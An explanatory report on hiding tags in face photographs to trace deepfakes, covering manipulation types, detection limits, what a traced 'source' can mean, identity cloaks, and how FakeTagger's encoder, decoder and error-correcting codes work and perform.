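# Tagging face images to trace deepfakes: what tags can and cannot show

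## Deepfaked faces and the idea of tagging pictures in advance

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording made or altered with AI tools to give a believable false impression of a person. Retouching and colour correction change pictures too, so Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, define deepfakes by their effect, which is to mislead people about "who did what, when, or where". Fraudsters use deepfakes heavily. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) lists among that year's cases fake videos of the Governor of the Bank of Italy in investment scams and invented celebrity endorsements for crypto schemes.

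One defence against deepfakes is to tag photographs before anyone manipulates them. Software hides a short message, the tag, in a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for the eye to notice. If a manipulated copy turns up later, other software tries to read the tag to identify the picture, account or publisher the copy came from.

### Four ways to fake a face

Researchers usually sort face manipulations into four kinds, which differ in how much of an existing photograph they keep.

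An identity swap puts one person's face onto a picture of another; DeepFaceLab is a well-known tool for it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, follow the usual convention of calling the inserted face the "source" and the picture that receives it the "target". These terms can be confusing when discussing where a fake came from, so this report calls the source the "face donor" and the target the "base picture". The base picture supplies pose, expression, lighting and background, but some tools keep more of it than others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that DeepFaceLab generates only the face area, while SimSwap, another swapping tool, also generates the background, so even the wall behind the person may consist of new pixels.

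Reenactment keeps a person's identity but changes their expression or movements. Face2Face transfers one person's expressions to a video of someone else, and related tools match a person's mouth movements to a new soundtrack. Attribute editing changes features such as hair, age or skin. STGAN, for example, can add eyeglasses or recolour hair. The distinction between the two is not strict. Yang and colleagues class LivePortrait as editing, although its makers describe it as portrait animation.

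The last kind is the wholly generated face. StyleGAN can turn random noise into a portrait of a person who does not exist. Such a portrait has no original to tag, so only the generator's operator can add a tag, as Google does with SynthID. Some papers nevertheless report that tags survive "entire synthesis", including *FakeTagger* (Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021), which describes an early tagging system for faces. In such tests, the generator rebuilds a photograph that already carries a tag, which is a different and easier case for tracing.

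### Looking for flaws afterwards, or marking beforehand

The older approach is passive detection, which works from the suspect picture alone. A detector is a program, now usually a neural network, that has learned from examples to spot artefacts such as blending seams, unnatural texture and odd frequency patterns. People are a poor substitute for a detector. In several of the earlier studies that *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews, untrained participants did little better than chance on high-quality fake faces.

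Deepfake detectors do very well on laboratory collections and much worse outside them. When Yang and colleagues ran existing detectors on videos from TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms, LAA-Net's accuracy was 69 percent, down from 99 percent on its benchmark. Some of the errors come from edits that ordinary users often make. Subtitles alone lowered another detector's accuracy from 90 percent to 48 percent. With heavy skin smoothing, a third detector mistook 39 percent of genuine images for fakes, up from 27 percent.

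Results are similar beyond faces. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about public events. Ten purpose-built visual detectors caught 28 percent of them on average, while eight general-purpose AI models caught 52 percent, with fewer false alarms.

Detection can still work. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately hard images. The best commercial service caught 99 percent of the fakes but also flagged three of the 21 genuine photographs. Yang and colleagues got better results on real-world clips after retraining detectors on newer material. The bigger difficulty is that people checking a suspect picture don't know whether the detector was trained on that kind of fake.

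Another reason for turning to tags is the kind of evidence they can provide. A detector returns a score, which a sceptic can always dispute. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Whether, Which, and Whose*, argue that such black-box verdicts give no credible chain of evidence, whereas a signal added before publication can. If a tag leads back to the original photograph, anyone can compare the two pictures. Gazis and colleagues describe this as the difference between asking "where did this come from?" and asking "does it look fake?"

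The argument from evidence seems the stronger of the two, since a new faking tool can defeat a tag reader just as it can defeat a detector. The network that reads a tag has usually been trained on samples of manipulation too. In *All in One*, for example, Wu, Wang and Guo (2026) trained their network against four face-manipulation models and kept a fifth back for testing.

Unlike detection, tagging works only for pictures that somebody tagged in time. Deshmukh and colleagues note that all such schemes depend on voluntary adoption and offer nothing for the many unmarked pictures already in circulation. Detectors remain the only recourse for those pictures.

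### What a tag is not

Metadata are text fields stored in an image file alongside the pixels, such as the date, the camera model or a caption. Anyone with ordinary software can edit them, and a screenshot does not copy them.

A signed record is metadata with cryptographic protection. Content Credentials, defined by the C2PA industry standard, attach a signed history to a file, and checking the signature exposes later tampering. Such a record can hold far more than a tag and gives much better proof of who vouched for the file. But it travels with the file, and Das, Adak and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAiW* that a platform's processing or an adversary can remove or corrupt it. A tag holds very little, but it sits in the picture itself and can survive a change of file format. The two can work together. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention in *Doctor Trigger* that C2PA allows "soft bindings",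 such as a tag in the pixels, which link a file back to a record it has lost.

A protective perturbation is easier to mistake for a tag, because it too consists of invisible pixel changes added before publication. It is meant to make the faking tool fail, so that the swapped face comes out visibly broken, and it carries no message. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) describes a perturbation of this kind and distinguishes it from a tag because a tag has to be read later, while a perturbation takes effect in the fake itself. Wang and colleagues rejected perturbations as fragile and easy to discover. Wu and colleagues add that perturbations can spoil legitimate uses of the same generative tools. A tag alone, however, does not make a portrait any harder to fake.

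### Was it changed, where, and what did it come from?

Wu and colleagues list three questions that people use a tag to answer: whether the picture is authentic or forged, which regions of the face someone manipulated, and whether the identifier of the picture's source can still be recovered. For group photographs, Zhang and colleagues reframe these as whether, which and whose, since a picture of five people needs an answer for each face.

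We can rarely answer all of these questions with a single tag, because they require opposite properties. A robust tag stays readable after a face swap, so it can be used to trace what a picture came from. A semi-fragile tag survives harmless processing such as mild compression but breaks when someone alters the face, so it can be used to detect the change. Once broken, it can no longer be used to identify the picture's source.

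What a readable tag shows therefore depends on its type. A readable semi-fragile tag is some evidence that the face is intact, but a readable robust tag is not, because it is designed to survive the fake. Lee and colleagues make this point about message recovery in general: "message survival alone does not establish face consistency." Designers have worked around the conflict, for instance by training two decoders for one tag, or by storing the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth in a robust tag and comparing them with the face now in the picture. The comparison can also show where the change is.

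### One photograph, from tagging to reading

Wang and colleagues imagine a social network using their system. Suppose Ana uploads a portrait. The platform checks the picture for an existing tag and finds none, so a neural network called the encoder writes Ana's account number into the pixels, and a registry records whose number it is. A newspaper could also tag pictures before publishing them. In Lee and colleagues' system, the publisher marks each face and keeps a private record of it.

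The scheme assumes that Ana uploaded the picture first. If a thief had posted the untagged portrait before her, it would have been tagged with the thief's number. The scheme also assumes that a thief cannot get an untagged copy, but there is probably one on her phone and perhaps another on a site she used years ago.

The platform compresses and shrinks the portrait for display. Ben takes a screenshot and crops it. The assumption is that the tag survives all this, and that Ben either does not know about it or cannot remove it.

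He then runs the portrait through a face-swap tool. If the portrait is the base picture, at least some of its pixels usually carry over into the fake, and the tag may come with them. If Ana is the face donor, the tool needs her likeness but doesn't have to copy any pixels from the portrait. Most tests of tags are implicitly designed for the first case.

Ben uploads the result. The tag is useful only if the platform runs the decoder that matches Ana's encoder and has access to the registry. The platform must also not have damaged the first tag by adding its own. *Uncovering and Mitigating Destructive Multi-Embedding Attacks in Deepfake Proactive Forensics* (2025) says earlier studies had overlooked this danger.

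Finally, the decoder, the network that reads tags, produces a string of bits. A typical decoder does this for any picture, tagged or not, so someone must have decided how close a match has to be. Suppose the match is close enough and the registry returns Ana's account. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, the platform then compares this account with the uploader's, which is Ben's, and raises an alarm because they differ.

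The largest assumption is that the alarm indicates a deepfake. It would also go off if Ana's sister had reposted the portrait unchanged, and it would not go off if Ana had faked her own picture. The mismatch is evidence only that one account uploaded a picture derived from another account's upload. Finding out whether anyone changed the face requires looking at the original or using a tag of another design. Comparing the accounts can also be difficult, as *DeepForgeSeal* (2025) warns that checking a robust tag against a known source can be "logistically complex" on social media.

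### How researchers measure success

Studies of tags often use the same five measures. The first two concern the message, the next two concern how the tagged picture looks, and the last concerns how well real pictures can be told from fake ones.

- Bit error rate is the number of wrongly read bits divided by the number of bits in the tag. Two wrong bits out of 16 give 12.5 percent; 50 percent is what coin tosses would achieve.
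- Full message recovery is the share of pictures from which the decoder gets every bit right. It is much stricter: if each bit of a 30-bit tag has an independent 1 percent chance of error, only about 74 percent of the messages arrive whole, unless the tag contains spare bits for correcting errors.
- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, tells how far the tagged picture departs from the untagged one, in decibels. For ordinary 8-bit images it equals 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. Higher is better. Lee and colleagues require at least 35 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of four or five steps on the 255-step brightness scale.
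- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the same two pictures patch by patch for brightness, contrast and structure. Identical pictures score 1, and Lee and colleagues require 0.98.
- AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real picture. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

AUC needs the most care because it depends on which two groups are compared. *PulseGuard* (2026) describes a detector that looks for bodily signals, such as the pulse, in video of a face. Its makers reported an AUC of 0.999 on face swaps. On newer talking-face fakes its AUC was 0.576, and on those from one tool, SadTalker, it was 0.384, which means the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

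A detector can also have a high AUC and still make poor decisions. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the commercial detector TruthScan had an AUC of 0.923 but flagged only 35 percent of the fakes at the standard cut-off, because it ranked the pictures well but gave most fakes low scores. Wu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9388 for their tag-based check. That figure measures how well the check separates tagged faces that someone manipulated from tagged faces that had only been compressed, blurred or resized. The comparison leaves out untagged pictures, which make up most of what people see online.

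## What "source" means: the altered picture, the face donor, the training photos and the maker

Developers of face tags often promise to trace a deepfake to its source. They may mean the photograph that was altered, the person whose face appears in the fake, the photographs used to train the deepfake tool, the tool itself, or the person who used it. Evidence that identifies one of these rarely identifies the others. For example, a tag might show with near certainty that a deepfake was made from Ana's portrait without showing who altered it.

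*FACETRACER* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "source" and "target" the other way round from most papers on face swapping. Its "source" is a fraudster in front of a camera, whose picture receives the new face, and its "target" is the person the fraudster impersonates. *FakeTracer* (Sun, Qi and colleagues, 2023) also calls the impersonated person the target. Readers comparing papers that report finding the source therefore need to check which person each system looks for.

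### What a face swap takes from each picture

Suppose Ben wants to put Ana's face on a stranger in a video. Ana is the face donor, and each frame of the video is a base picture. SimSwap and most other current tools handle the two in roughly the same way:

1. The tool finds the face in Ana's photograph, crops it and scales it to a small standard size, often 112 by 112 pixels.
2. An identity encoder, a network borrowed from face recognition, turns the crop into a list of numbers, typically 512. This list is the identity vector.
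3. Another network extracts from the base picture what the fake should keep, such as pose, expression and gaze.
4. The tool combines the two and draws a new face. SimSwap does this by rescaling and shifting the features of the base picture by amounts it computes from Ana's identity vector.

Software compares two identity vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|). The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated faces. Two photographs of the same person rarely score 1. Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.8 between video frames of the same person in different poses.

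The base picture influences the fake much more directly than Ana's photograph does. Some tools keep the pixels around the face unchanged, and others redraw them from the base picture's features. A tag in the base picture can therefore survive the swap. *Towards Generalized Proactive Defense against Face Swapping with Contour-Hybrid Watermark* (2025) describes a tag placed around the face, including in the ears and hair, because a swap heavily alters the face itself. In *Dual Defense* (2023), Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained their decoder on pictures that had already gone through a swap tool, and they report reading the tag with 99 percent accuracy.

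By contrast, the tool no longer needs Ana's photograph once it has her identity vector. The encoder reduces a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, which contains 37,632 colour values, to a vector of 512 numbers. Those numbers could still hold a 30-bit tag, but the encoder is trained to produce nearly the same vector for any photograph of Ana, so it learns to disregard whatever differs from one photograph to the next. *ID-Eraser* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) observes that such encoders largely neutralise small pixel changes, and a tag is a small pixel change. There is therefore no evident way for a tag in the donor's photograph to reach the fake.

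This is an inference from the mechanism. Researchers do not seem to have published a direct test, which would involve tagging only the donor's photograph, making a swap and trying to read the tag from the result. The nearest evidence comes from *NullSwap* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which added four existing protective perturbations to donors' photographs, ran the photographs through five swap tools and compared the resulting faces with those from clean photographs. For three of the perturbations, the average similarity was between about 0.87 and 0.89, so they disturbed the donor's identity less than a change of pose might. The fourth, DF-RAP, averaged about 0.75, mainly because it worked well against SimSwap.

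If pixel changes designed to disrupt a fake have so little effect when made in the donor's photo, an ordinary tag probably has even less. But the experiment measured likeness, not whether a message survived, so it doesn't rule out a faint trace of the tag. Wang and colleagues' own perturbation, which they aimed directly at identity encoders, had a larger effect and lowered the similarity to 0.33.

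### A victim's face on a stranger's video

Sexual deepfakes often combine one person's face with another person's body. *Beauty and the Beast* (2026), which describes a perturbation for face donors' photographs, assumes that the attacker collects pictures of the victim and picks any base picture, such as a photo of a pornographic actor. The victim has no access to the base picture beforehand.

Ana could tag every portrait she posts and still find none of those tags in such a fake. If a film studio had tagged the original video, that tag would lead to the studio. This would still help Ana, because the original would show another woman's face on the same body. But she would need a stranger to have tagged the video, and someone with access to the stranger's registry to look up the tag.

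Wang and colleagues conclude that defenders have mostly been protecting the wrong picture. They call the donors "the real victims" because viewers recognise them and they suffer the scandal, while the people in the original video "may not require protection". Luo and colleagues add that protecting one base picture doesn't help the donor, since the attacker can choose another.

People in base pictures may still need protection, even though the point about recognition is sound. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind* points out that "there are at least two people in every deepfake", the person it impersonates and the person whose face it covers but whose body it leaves exposed. According to ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026), people are using adult content creators' bodies in deepfake pornography without their consent.

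In *Dual Defense*, Zhang and colleagues give another reason to protect base pictures. They argue that even after a swap, a picture may keep background information that connects it with the original person, and somebody can use the picture to spread false news. If the tag contains a timestamp or a note of the scene, the owner can extract the tag and show where the picture came from. So a tag in the base picture mostly helps the people who appear in it or own it, and helps the donor only indirectly, by leading to the original.

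For donors, researchers have turned from tags to cloaks. A cloak is a protective change to a photograph that misleads the identity encoder, so that the face in the fake no longer resembles the donor. NullSwap is one example. Another, ID-Eraser, alters the identity vector and has a network redraw the portrait to match. Across five swap tools, the faces in fakes made from protected photographs had an average similarity of 0.504 to those from clean photographs. Neither cloak contains a message, so nobody can use either to trace anything. In *Phantom*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a cloak from Samsung that can steer face recognition towards a chosen person, but they do not use that person as a marker for tracing.

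*PhantomSeal* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that selects a second face, the cloak identity, and invisibly changes Ana's photograph so that a swap tool extracts something close to that face. When Ben makes his fake, the result looks like the cloak identity instead of Ana. An investigator can then compare the face in the fake with a registry of cloak identities. In tests with SimSwap, the cloak cut the attack's success rate to 0.30 percent, and the system correctly identified 97.97 percent of the manipulated content.

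Red Sky Alliance, a security company, gives further details of the work in *When Your Photo Stops Being Yours*. Without the cloak, nearly all the attacks succeeded. The cloak can be an invented face from StyleGAN3, which avoids borrowing a real person's identity. The whole process can take less than two seconds on a powerful home computer. The method also protects photographs that an attacker uses as base pictures, where the swap usually fails or has visible defects.

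How much a match proves depends on how the platform assigns cloaks. Red Sky Alliance suggests a rotating pool of invented faces and says that a match could show which original photograph was involved. That would work only if no other photograph had the same cloak, or if other evidence separated the candidates. A more basic problem is that the protection and the trace rely on the same signal. If an attacker strips the cloak and produces a convincing fake of Ana, the fake she would most want to trace, the trace probably disappears too. Strong removal attacks remain an open problem, as do generators that work from a text prompt and a loose reference to a person, which follow a different process from face swapping.

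### A victim's own photograph, edited

Tags work best when the fake is an altered version of Ana's own photograph. Ben may have changed her expression, made her look older or put someone else's face on her body. In each case the fake is built from her photograph's pixels, so a robust tag may lead back to the portrait she uploaded.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Which Face and Whose Identity?*, put a separate identity message into each face in a group photograph. If Ben later replaces one of five faces, the decoder can show which face he changed and who was there before. The "source" here is the person whose face was replaced. The message contains no information about the donor of the new face or about Ben.

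Finding Ana's portrait also leaves its route to Ben unexplained. He may have taken it from her page, or from a friend's repost.

### A live scam call

According to Hong Kong police, fraudsters posed as a company's chief financial officer in a video conference in January 2024 and persuaded a finance worker to pay out $25 million. Zhang and colleagues use the case to show what face swapping makes possible. In a live swap of this kind, the face donor is the financial officer and the base picture is the fraudster's camera feed. Nobody has tagged that feed, and the fraudster has no reason to. The officer's published portraits may well contain tags, but the swap tool needs only the officer's likeness from them.

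A fraudster could use downloaded footage of someone else as the base. Zhang and colleagues think this is less likely in a scam, because new footage gives the fraudster more control and downloaded footage may contain a tag or lead an investigator to the original. So they built FaceTracer, which looks for the hidden person without using a tag.

FaceTracer works because face swaps don't remove all of the fraudster's identity. Some of it remains in areas that a swap changes only slightly, such as the hair, the forehead and the shape of the face. Some also carries over through features that swap tools treat as only expression. To show this, the developers generated 50 images of each of six invented people with very similar expressions and trained a simple classifier on the expression features alone. It told the six people apart with more than 99 percent accuracy.

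FaceTracer first computes an identity vector for the suspicious face. This vector combines information about both people but mostly resembles the impersonated one. If investigators have a reference photograph of the impersonated person, a second network uses it to remove that person's contribution. The program then compares the remainder with a pool of known faces, such as a police database, and ranks the closest matches.

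With reference photographs, the fraudster ranked first in 98 to 99 percent of tests on four swap tools. When neither training nor testing used reference photographs, the fraudster ranked first in 92 to 99 percent. An ordinary face recognition network identified the fraudster in less than 0.1 percent of tests, because it tended to find the impersonated person. Accuracy with reference photographs stayed at 96 percent or higher even when the face was swapped twice. Accuracy was lower for MegaFS and DiffSwap, which do not separate identity from expression in the usual way.

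These figures come from favourable conditions. The pool contained at most 2,000 identities, far fewer than a national database, and the right person was always in it. Zhang and colleagues say their collection of celebrity portraits, CelebA-HQ, contains 30,000 identities, but Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both count 30,000 images of 6,217 people. If FaceTracer's developers divided the collection by image, some people may have appeared in both the training and test material, which would inflate the results. On FF++, a video collection with no such overlap, FaceTracer did not do well from a single frame. Its developers attribute this to low resolution, and using more frames helped considerably.

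Even a correct match identifies only the person in the base picture. In a live call, that is presumably the fraudster or an accomplice. But if Ben made his fake from a downloaded video, FaceTracer would find the stranger in the video, who may know nothing about the fake. A match is therefore risky as evidence of guilt unless investigators have other evidence that the footage was filmed for the fake. *DFREC* (2024) describes a related system that tries to reconstruct both the donor's face and the hidden one from the fake alone. That system would have the same problem.

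### A model trained on the victim's photographs

DeepFaceLab and similar tools learn to reproduce particular people's faces. A shared encoder compresses pictures of both Ana and the stranger, and a separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face. To make the fake, Ben passes the stranger's frame through the encoder and then through Ana's decoder, which draws Ana's face with the stranger's expression.

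Here Ana's photographs can influence the fake. Her decoder may have learned from thousands of them, and it can pick up a feature they all share. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with visible marks. They marked every training photograph of one person with a blue circle on the tip of the nose and a red circle in a random place. The finished model drew faces with the blue circle but without the red one. It had evidently learned the blue circle as part of the face and treated the red one as background.

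Their system, FakeTracer, replaces the circles with two faint patterns. The lasting pattern encodes eight bits, and the software adds it to all of a user's photographs so that a model will learn it. The erasable pattern sets chosen positions in the blue channel to preset values, which the model fails to reproduce. A picture with both patterns is one of Ana's protected originals, while one with only the lasting pattern counts as a fake. FakeTracer treats a picture with neither as real, though it could also be a fake from a model trained on unprotected photographs.

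Sun and colleagues trained models on six pairs of people, with around 4,000 face images of each person. FakeTracer classified 95 percent of the fakes and 84 percent of the real faces correctly. The false alarms on real faces are unsurprising because the message was only eight bits long. A match required 75 percent of the bits, or six out of eight, and random guesses would get at least six right about one time in seven.

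The training material must also contain enough protected pictures, which is the harder condition to meet. When three quarters of the photographs carried the patterns, FakeTracer caught 80 percent of the fakes, and with half it caught 58 percent. Ana would have to protect most of the pictures Ben might collect, including those her friends and employer post. The quality of the model also matters, as FakeTracer caught 87 percent of fakes from DeepFaceLab but only 55 percent from models that produced faces 64 pixels wide.

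The protection also lowers image quality. The protected photographs had an average SSIM of 0.89, well below the 0.98 that Lee and colleagues require for their own system. Twenty volunteers were about as sure as before that a set of protected photographs showed one person, but they could have been this sure even if they noticed the pattern.

FakeTracer also needs a copy of the lasting pattern to read the message, so an investigator must have Ana's pattern, or a list that includes it, before checking whether her photographs trained the model. A match would support the claim that someone trained a model on her protected pictures. But models can change hands, so the person who trained this one may not have made the fake.

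### A face that belongs to nobody

A fully generated face has no base picture and no face donor. Many real faces influenced the generator during training, but none is the original of the portrait. FaceTracer would have no hidden person to find, and a tag on someone's holiday photos would be irrelevant.

The operator's own tag, such as SynthID, identifies only the generator. A developer can tag the output of a face-swap tool in the same way. *Robust Secure Swap* describes a tool that blocks swaps involving a protected list of people and tags the rest of its output. Its developers read the tags with more than 99 percent accuracy and could use them to tell different models apart. This kind of tag doesn't require the donor or the owner of the base picture to have taken precautions, so it could also help when a victim's face is put on a stranger's video, but only if Ben uses a tool that adds one.

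A generator's tag shows that all or part of a picture passed through a certain tool, but not whether anyone used the picture to deceive. A made-up model in an advertisement and the portrait on a fraudulent dating profile could come from the same service and carry identical tags.

### From a tag to a person

Some tags identify a person. *DIP-Watermark* (2024) describes a scheme in which a platform checks a user's real identity before the user uploads a picture, and registers a tag for that user. The platform keeps the decoder, which regulators may also use. If Ben alters Ana's portrait, the tag identifies Ana, the victim, and an investigator who thought it identified the maker would accuse the wrong person. The tag record would include Ben only if the platform also tagged his upload, and that tag would show that he posted the fake without showing who made it.

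A publisher can also put a different tag in each recipient's copy. Suppose a photo agency sends a portrait to three newspapers, one of them in Madrid. If the Madrid newspaper's tag turns up in a fake, the fake derives from that newspaper's copy. This could narrow an investigation a good deal, especially if the portrait was never public.

The closest system in the work on faces is Doctor Trigger, which Lee and colleagues designed to check a picture against one particular published version. Their software treats an image as a sum of waves and shifts selected waves in the face very slightly in one direction or the other, following a secret key. To check a copy, it measures the remaining shifts and scores how well they match the key. In the ideal case, the score is about 1 for the published version and 0 for the unpublished original, although the two look alike. Checking with wrong keys gives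 scores that are zero on average.

In principle, a publisher could use a separate key for every recipient. Lee and colleagues tested whether their method can tell published versions from originals and right keys from wrong ones, but not whether it can identify which of many recipients leaked an image. Whoever requests a check must also say which record to use.

Even a perfect match with the Madrid copy would leave several explanations open. An employee may have made the fake, an intruder may have stolen the file, or a reader may have copied the portrait after the newspaper published it. Lee and colleagues similarly note that knowing whether a face went through ordinary processing or a swap does not show what the editor meant to do.

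None of these tags identifies the maker by itself, partly because of timing. Ana, her platform or the agency tags the picture before Ben uses it, so that tag cannot contain anything about him. A generator adds its tag while Ben is using it, and its operator could include a number for each account or request. A log of those numbers would then link the tag to an account. Investigators would still need login records, payment details or the contents of a computer to show that Ben was using that account.

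## How a tag is written into a face picture and read back

A tag can lead to Ana's portrait only if the decoder can still read it after Ben has altered the face. To make this possible, developers of most current systems train the encoder and decoder together. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach for photographs in general. FakeTagger, released in 2020 and published in 2021, extended it to deepfakes, and later systems have kept most of FakeTagger's parts.

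Wang and colleagues, who developed FakeTagger, first tried two older ways of hiding a message. One overwrites the last binary digit of chosen colour values, which changes each value by at most one step on the 255-step scale. The other uses the discrete wavelet transform to separate a picture into coarse and fine detail, then hides the message in the numbers that describe this detail. Both methods failed after all four kinds of face manipulation. It is fairly clear why the last-digit method failed, since a faking tool computes new colour values whose last digits need not match the old ones.

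### The parts of FakeTagger

The message is usually a user's account number. Most of the experiments used 30 bits, enough for 2³⁰ (just over a billion) different numbers. Wang and colleagues consider that sufficient for a social network, although whether it is depends on the risk of chance matches as well as the number of users.

Wang and colleagues next apply channel coding, a telecommunications technique in which the sender adds spare bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. They treat the faking tool as a noisy telephone line and expand the 30 bits to 150 before hiding them.

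A simple code shows why this helps. Suppose a face swap flips each bit independently with a probability of 0.05. A bare 30-bit message then arrives whole with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. Now suppose the encoder writes every bit five times and the decoder takes a majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five copies flip, which has a probability of

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

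All 30 votes come out right with a probability of (1 − 0.0012)³⁰, or about 97 percent.

FakeTagger uses a learned code called NECST instead of repetition. A neural network learns to turn short messages into longer ones and recover the originals after a simulated channel flips some of the bits. According to *Neural Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2018), which introduced NECST, developers have to train it separately for each code length. Wang and colleagues chose it over LDPC, an established family of error-correcting codes, because they thought LDPC required an impractical estimate of the noise. But they also made an assumption about noise when they trained NECST, namely that every bit was equally likely to flip, whatever happened to the others.

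Real errors tend to cluster. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) studied a system that gives each bit its own square of the picture. When they blanked out a fifth of the picture, 9 to 10 percent of the bits were wrong. This is the expected error rate if the decoder guessed the bits in the blank area, getting half of them right, and read the rest correctly. If all five copies of a bit had been in that area, a majority vote would not have recovered it.

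Errors can also cluster in particular pictures. Suppose one picture in ten has half its bits wrong and the other nine have no errors. The average bit error rate is again 5 percent, but 90 percent of bare messages are read back correctly, rather than 21 percent, and repetition does not help with the tenth picture. The average bit error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a tag will lead to the right account.

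The encoder takes the portrait and the 150 bits and produces a tagged portrait. It is a U-Net, a network that condenses a picture in stages and then expands it, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. The network learns during training which pixels should represent which bits. HiDDeN supplies the whole message at every point in the picture so that its encoder can write any bit anywhere.

During training, a component that simulates deepfake manipulation sits between the encoder and the decoder. It takes the tagged portrait and returns a faked one. Wang and colleagues call it the GAN simulator, after generative adversarial networks, the kind of image generator behind most deepfake tools at the time. In real use, Ben's tool replaces the simulator.

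The decoder then takes the faked portrait as input, without the original. Its seven convolutional layers detect patterns in small patches of the picture, and a last layer outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 150 bits. Finally, the channel decoder uses the spare bits to correct errors and returns the 30-bit account number.

### How a simulated fake teaches the tag to survive

Training needs a score for how badly the networks are doing, which engineers call a loss. FakeTagger has one for the message and one for the picture:

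message loss = λ‖X̃ − X′‖²

image loss = α‖I − Ĩ‖² + βL_G(Ĩ)

Here X′ is the 150 bits that the encoder wrote and X̃ is what the decoder read. I is the original portrait and Ĩ is the tagged one. L_G is a penalty from another network, which scores whether the tagged portrait looks natural. The weights λ, α and β set how much each term counts. If the encoder left the portrait untouched, the first image term would be zero but the decoder would have nothing to read, so training has to find a compromise between preserving the portrait and making the bits readable.

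In each round of training, the encoder hides a random message in a portrait, the simulator fakes the portrait and the decoder tries to read the message. The software then works backwards from the errors, through the decoder and the simulated fake to the encoder, calculating how a small change in each network's settings would alter the losses. It adjusts the settings to reduce them. If the simulator wipes out fine texture, for example, a message hidden there produces a large loss. The encoder then shifts towards changes that the simulator carries over into the fake, and the decoder learns to recognise those changes in the fake.

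Zhu and colleagues had already shown that training with distortion matters for ordinary processing such as JPEG compression. When they trained their networks without any distortion, the decoder got 50 percent of the bits right after compression, no better than guessing. Training with simulated compression raised this to 85 percent. They had to simulate it because JPEG rounds numbers. A small change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards, so the backward calculation can't determine how to improve the encoder. Their simulation instead deletes the kind of fine detail that JPEG tends to discard.

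Even reading 85 percent of the bits correctly would rarely be enough to recover a whole message. In preliminary tests by Zhu and colleagues, an error-correcting code reliably restored messages with up to 5 percent of their bits wrong, but restored fewer than a tenth of messages once the errors reached 10 percent.

Training a better decoder once fakes appear may not make up for skipping the simulation. Bistroń and Piotrowski tested the equivalent for compression. They kept an encoder that had been trained without JPEG and trained only the decoder on compressed pictures. At a compression setting included in the training, the bit error rate rose from 29 to 40 percent. They think the compressed pictures no longer contained the information, so no decoder could recover it. However, they tested only one decoder design, and they note that training the decoder alone did improve accuracy for Video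 Seal, another tagging system. Video Seal's encoder and decoder had already been trained together, though.

### What FakeTagger recovered

Wang and colleagues tested FakeTagger on portraits from CelebA-HQ, using four deepfake tools. In some tests, the simulator was the same tool that later made the fakes. In others, it was a general substitute from an earlier project, AutoGAN, which breaks a picture down and rebuilds it much as a GAN would. The table gives the share of messages recovered in full, averaged over three picture sizes.

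| Manipulation | Tool | Known tool, no spare bits | Known tool, with spare bits | Unknown tool, with spare bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | DeepFaceLab | 84.5% | 96.8% | 87.7% |
| Reenactment | Face2Face | 82.8% | 96.2% | 88.0% |
| Entire synthesis | StyleGAN | 75.5% | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Attribute editing (skin colour) | STGAN | 84.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% |

The last column, which covers unknown tools, is the most relevant to real use because a platform cannot know which tool Ben will choose. About one message in ten was lost there even with the spare bits, and more than 40 percent were lost without them.

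In the "entire synthesis" test, StyleGAN generated a close copy of a tagged portrait, since an invented face would have had no original to tag. This was the hardest of the four tests when FakeTagger had trained on StyleGAN, probably because every pixel in the copy was new. The same test was the easiest when FakeTagger had not trained on the tools being tested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stand-in used in training, which also rebuilds whole portraits and so works more like StyleGAN than like a face-swapping tool. A tag's survival seems to depend heavily on how closely the training resembled the eventual fake.

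Spare bits helped, though less than the repetition example would suggest. If errors were independent, an 84.5 percent success rate for bare messages would mean that about 0.6 percent of bits flipped. At that rate, writing each bit five times should have made almost every message recoverable, but FakeTagger recovered 96.8 percent. Clustered errors may explain part of the difference. The encoder also had to fit 150 bits into a portrait instead of 30, which probably made each bit harder to read.

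Wang and colleagues then compressed, resized and blurred the fakes and added noise to them. They report only minor changes in recovery as these distortions grew stronger. The rebuilt StyleGAN portraits were the most sensitive, especially to compression and noise.

The face-swap result is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they tagged the base picture or the face donor's photograph, which greatly affects how likely the tag is to survive. DeepFaceLab also normally learns from thousands of pictures of each person, whereas CelebA-HQ has about five per person, and they do not explain how they handled this shortage. They report no tests on untagged pictures, so their results do not include a rate of false matches.

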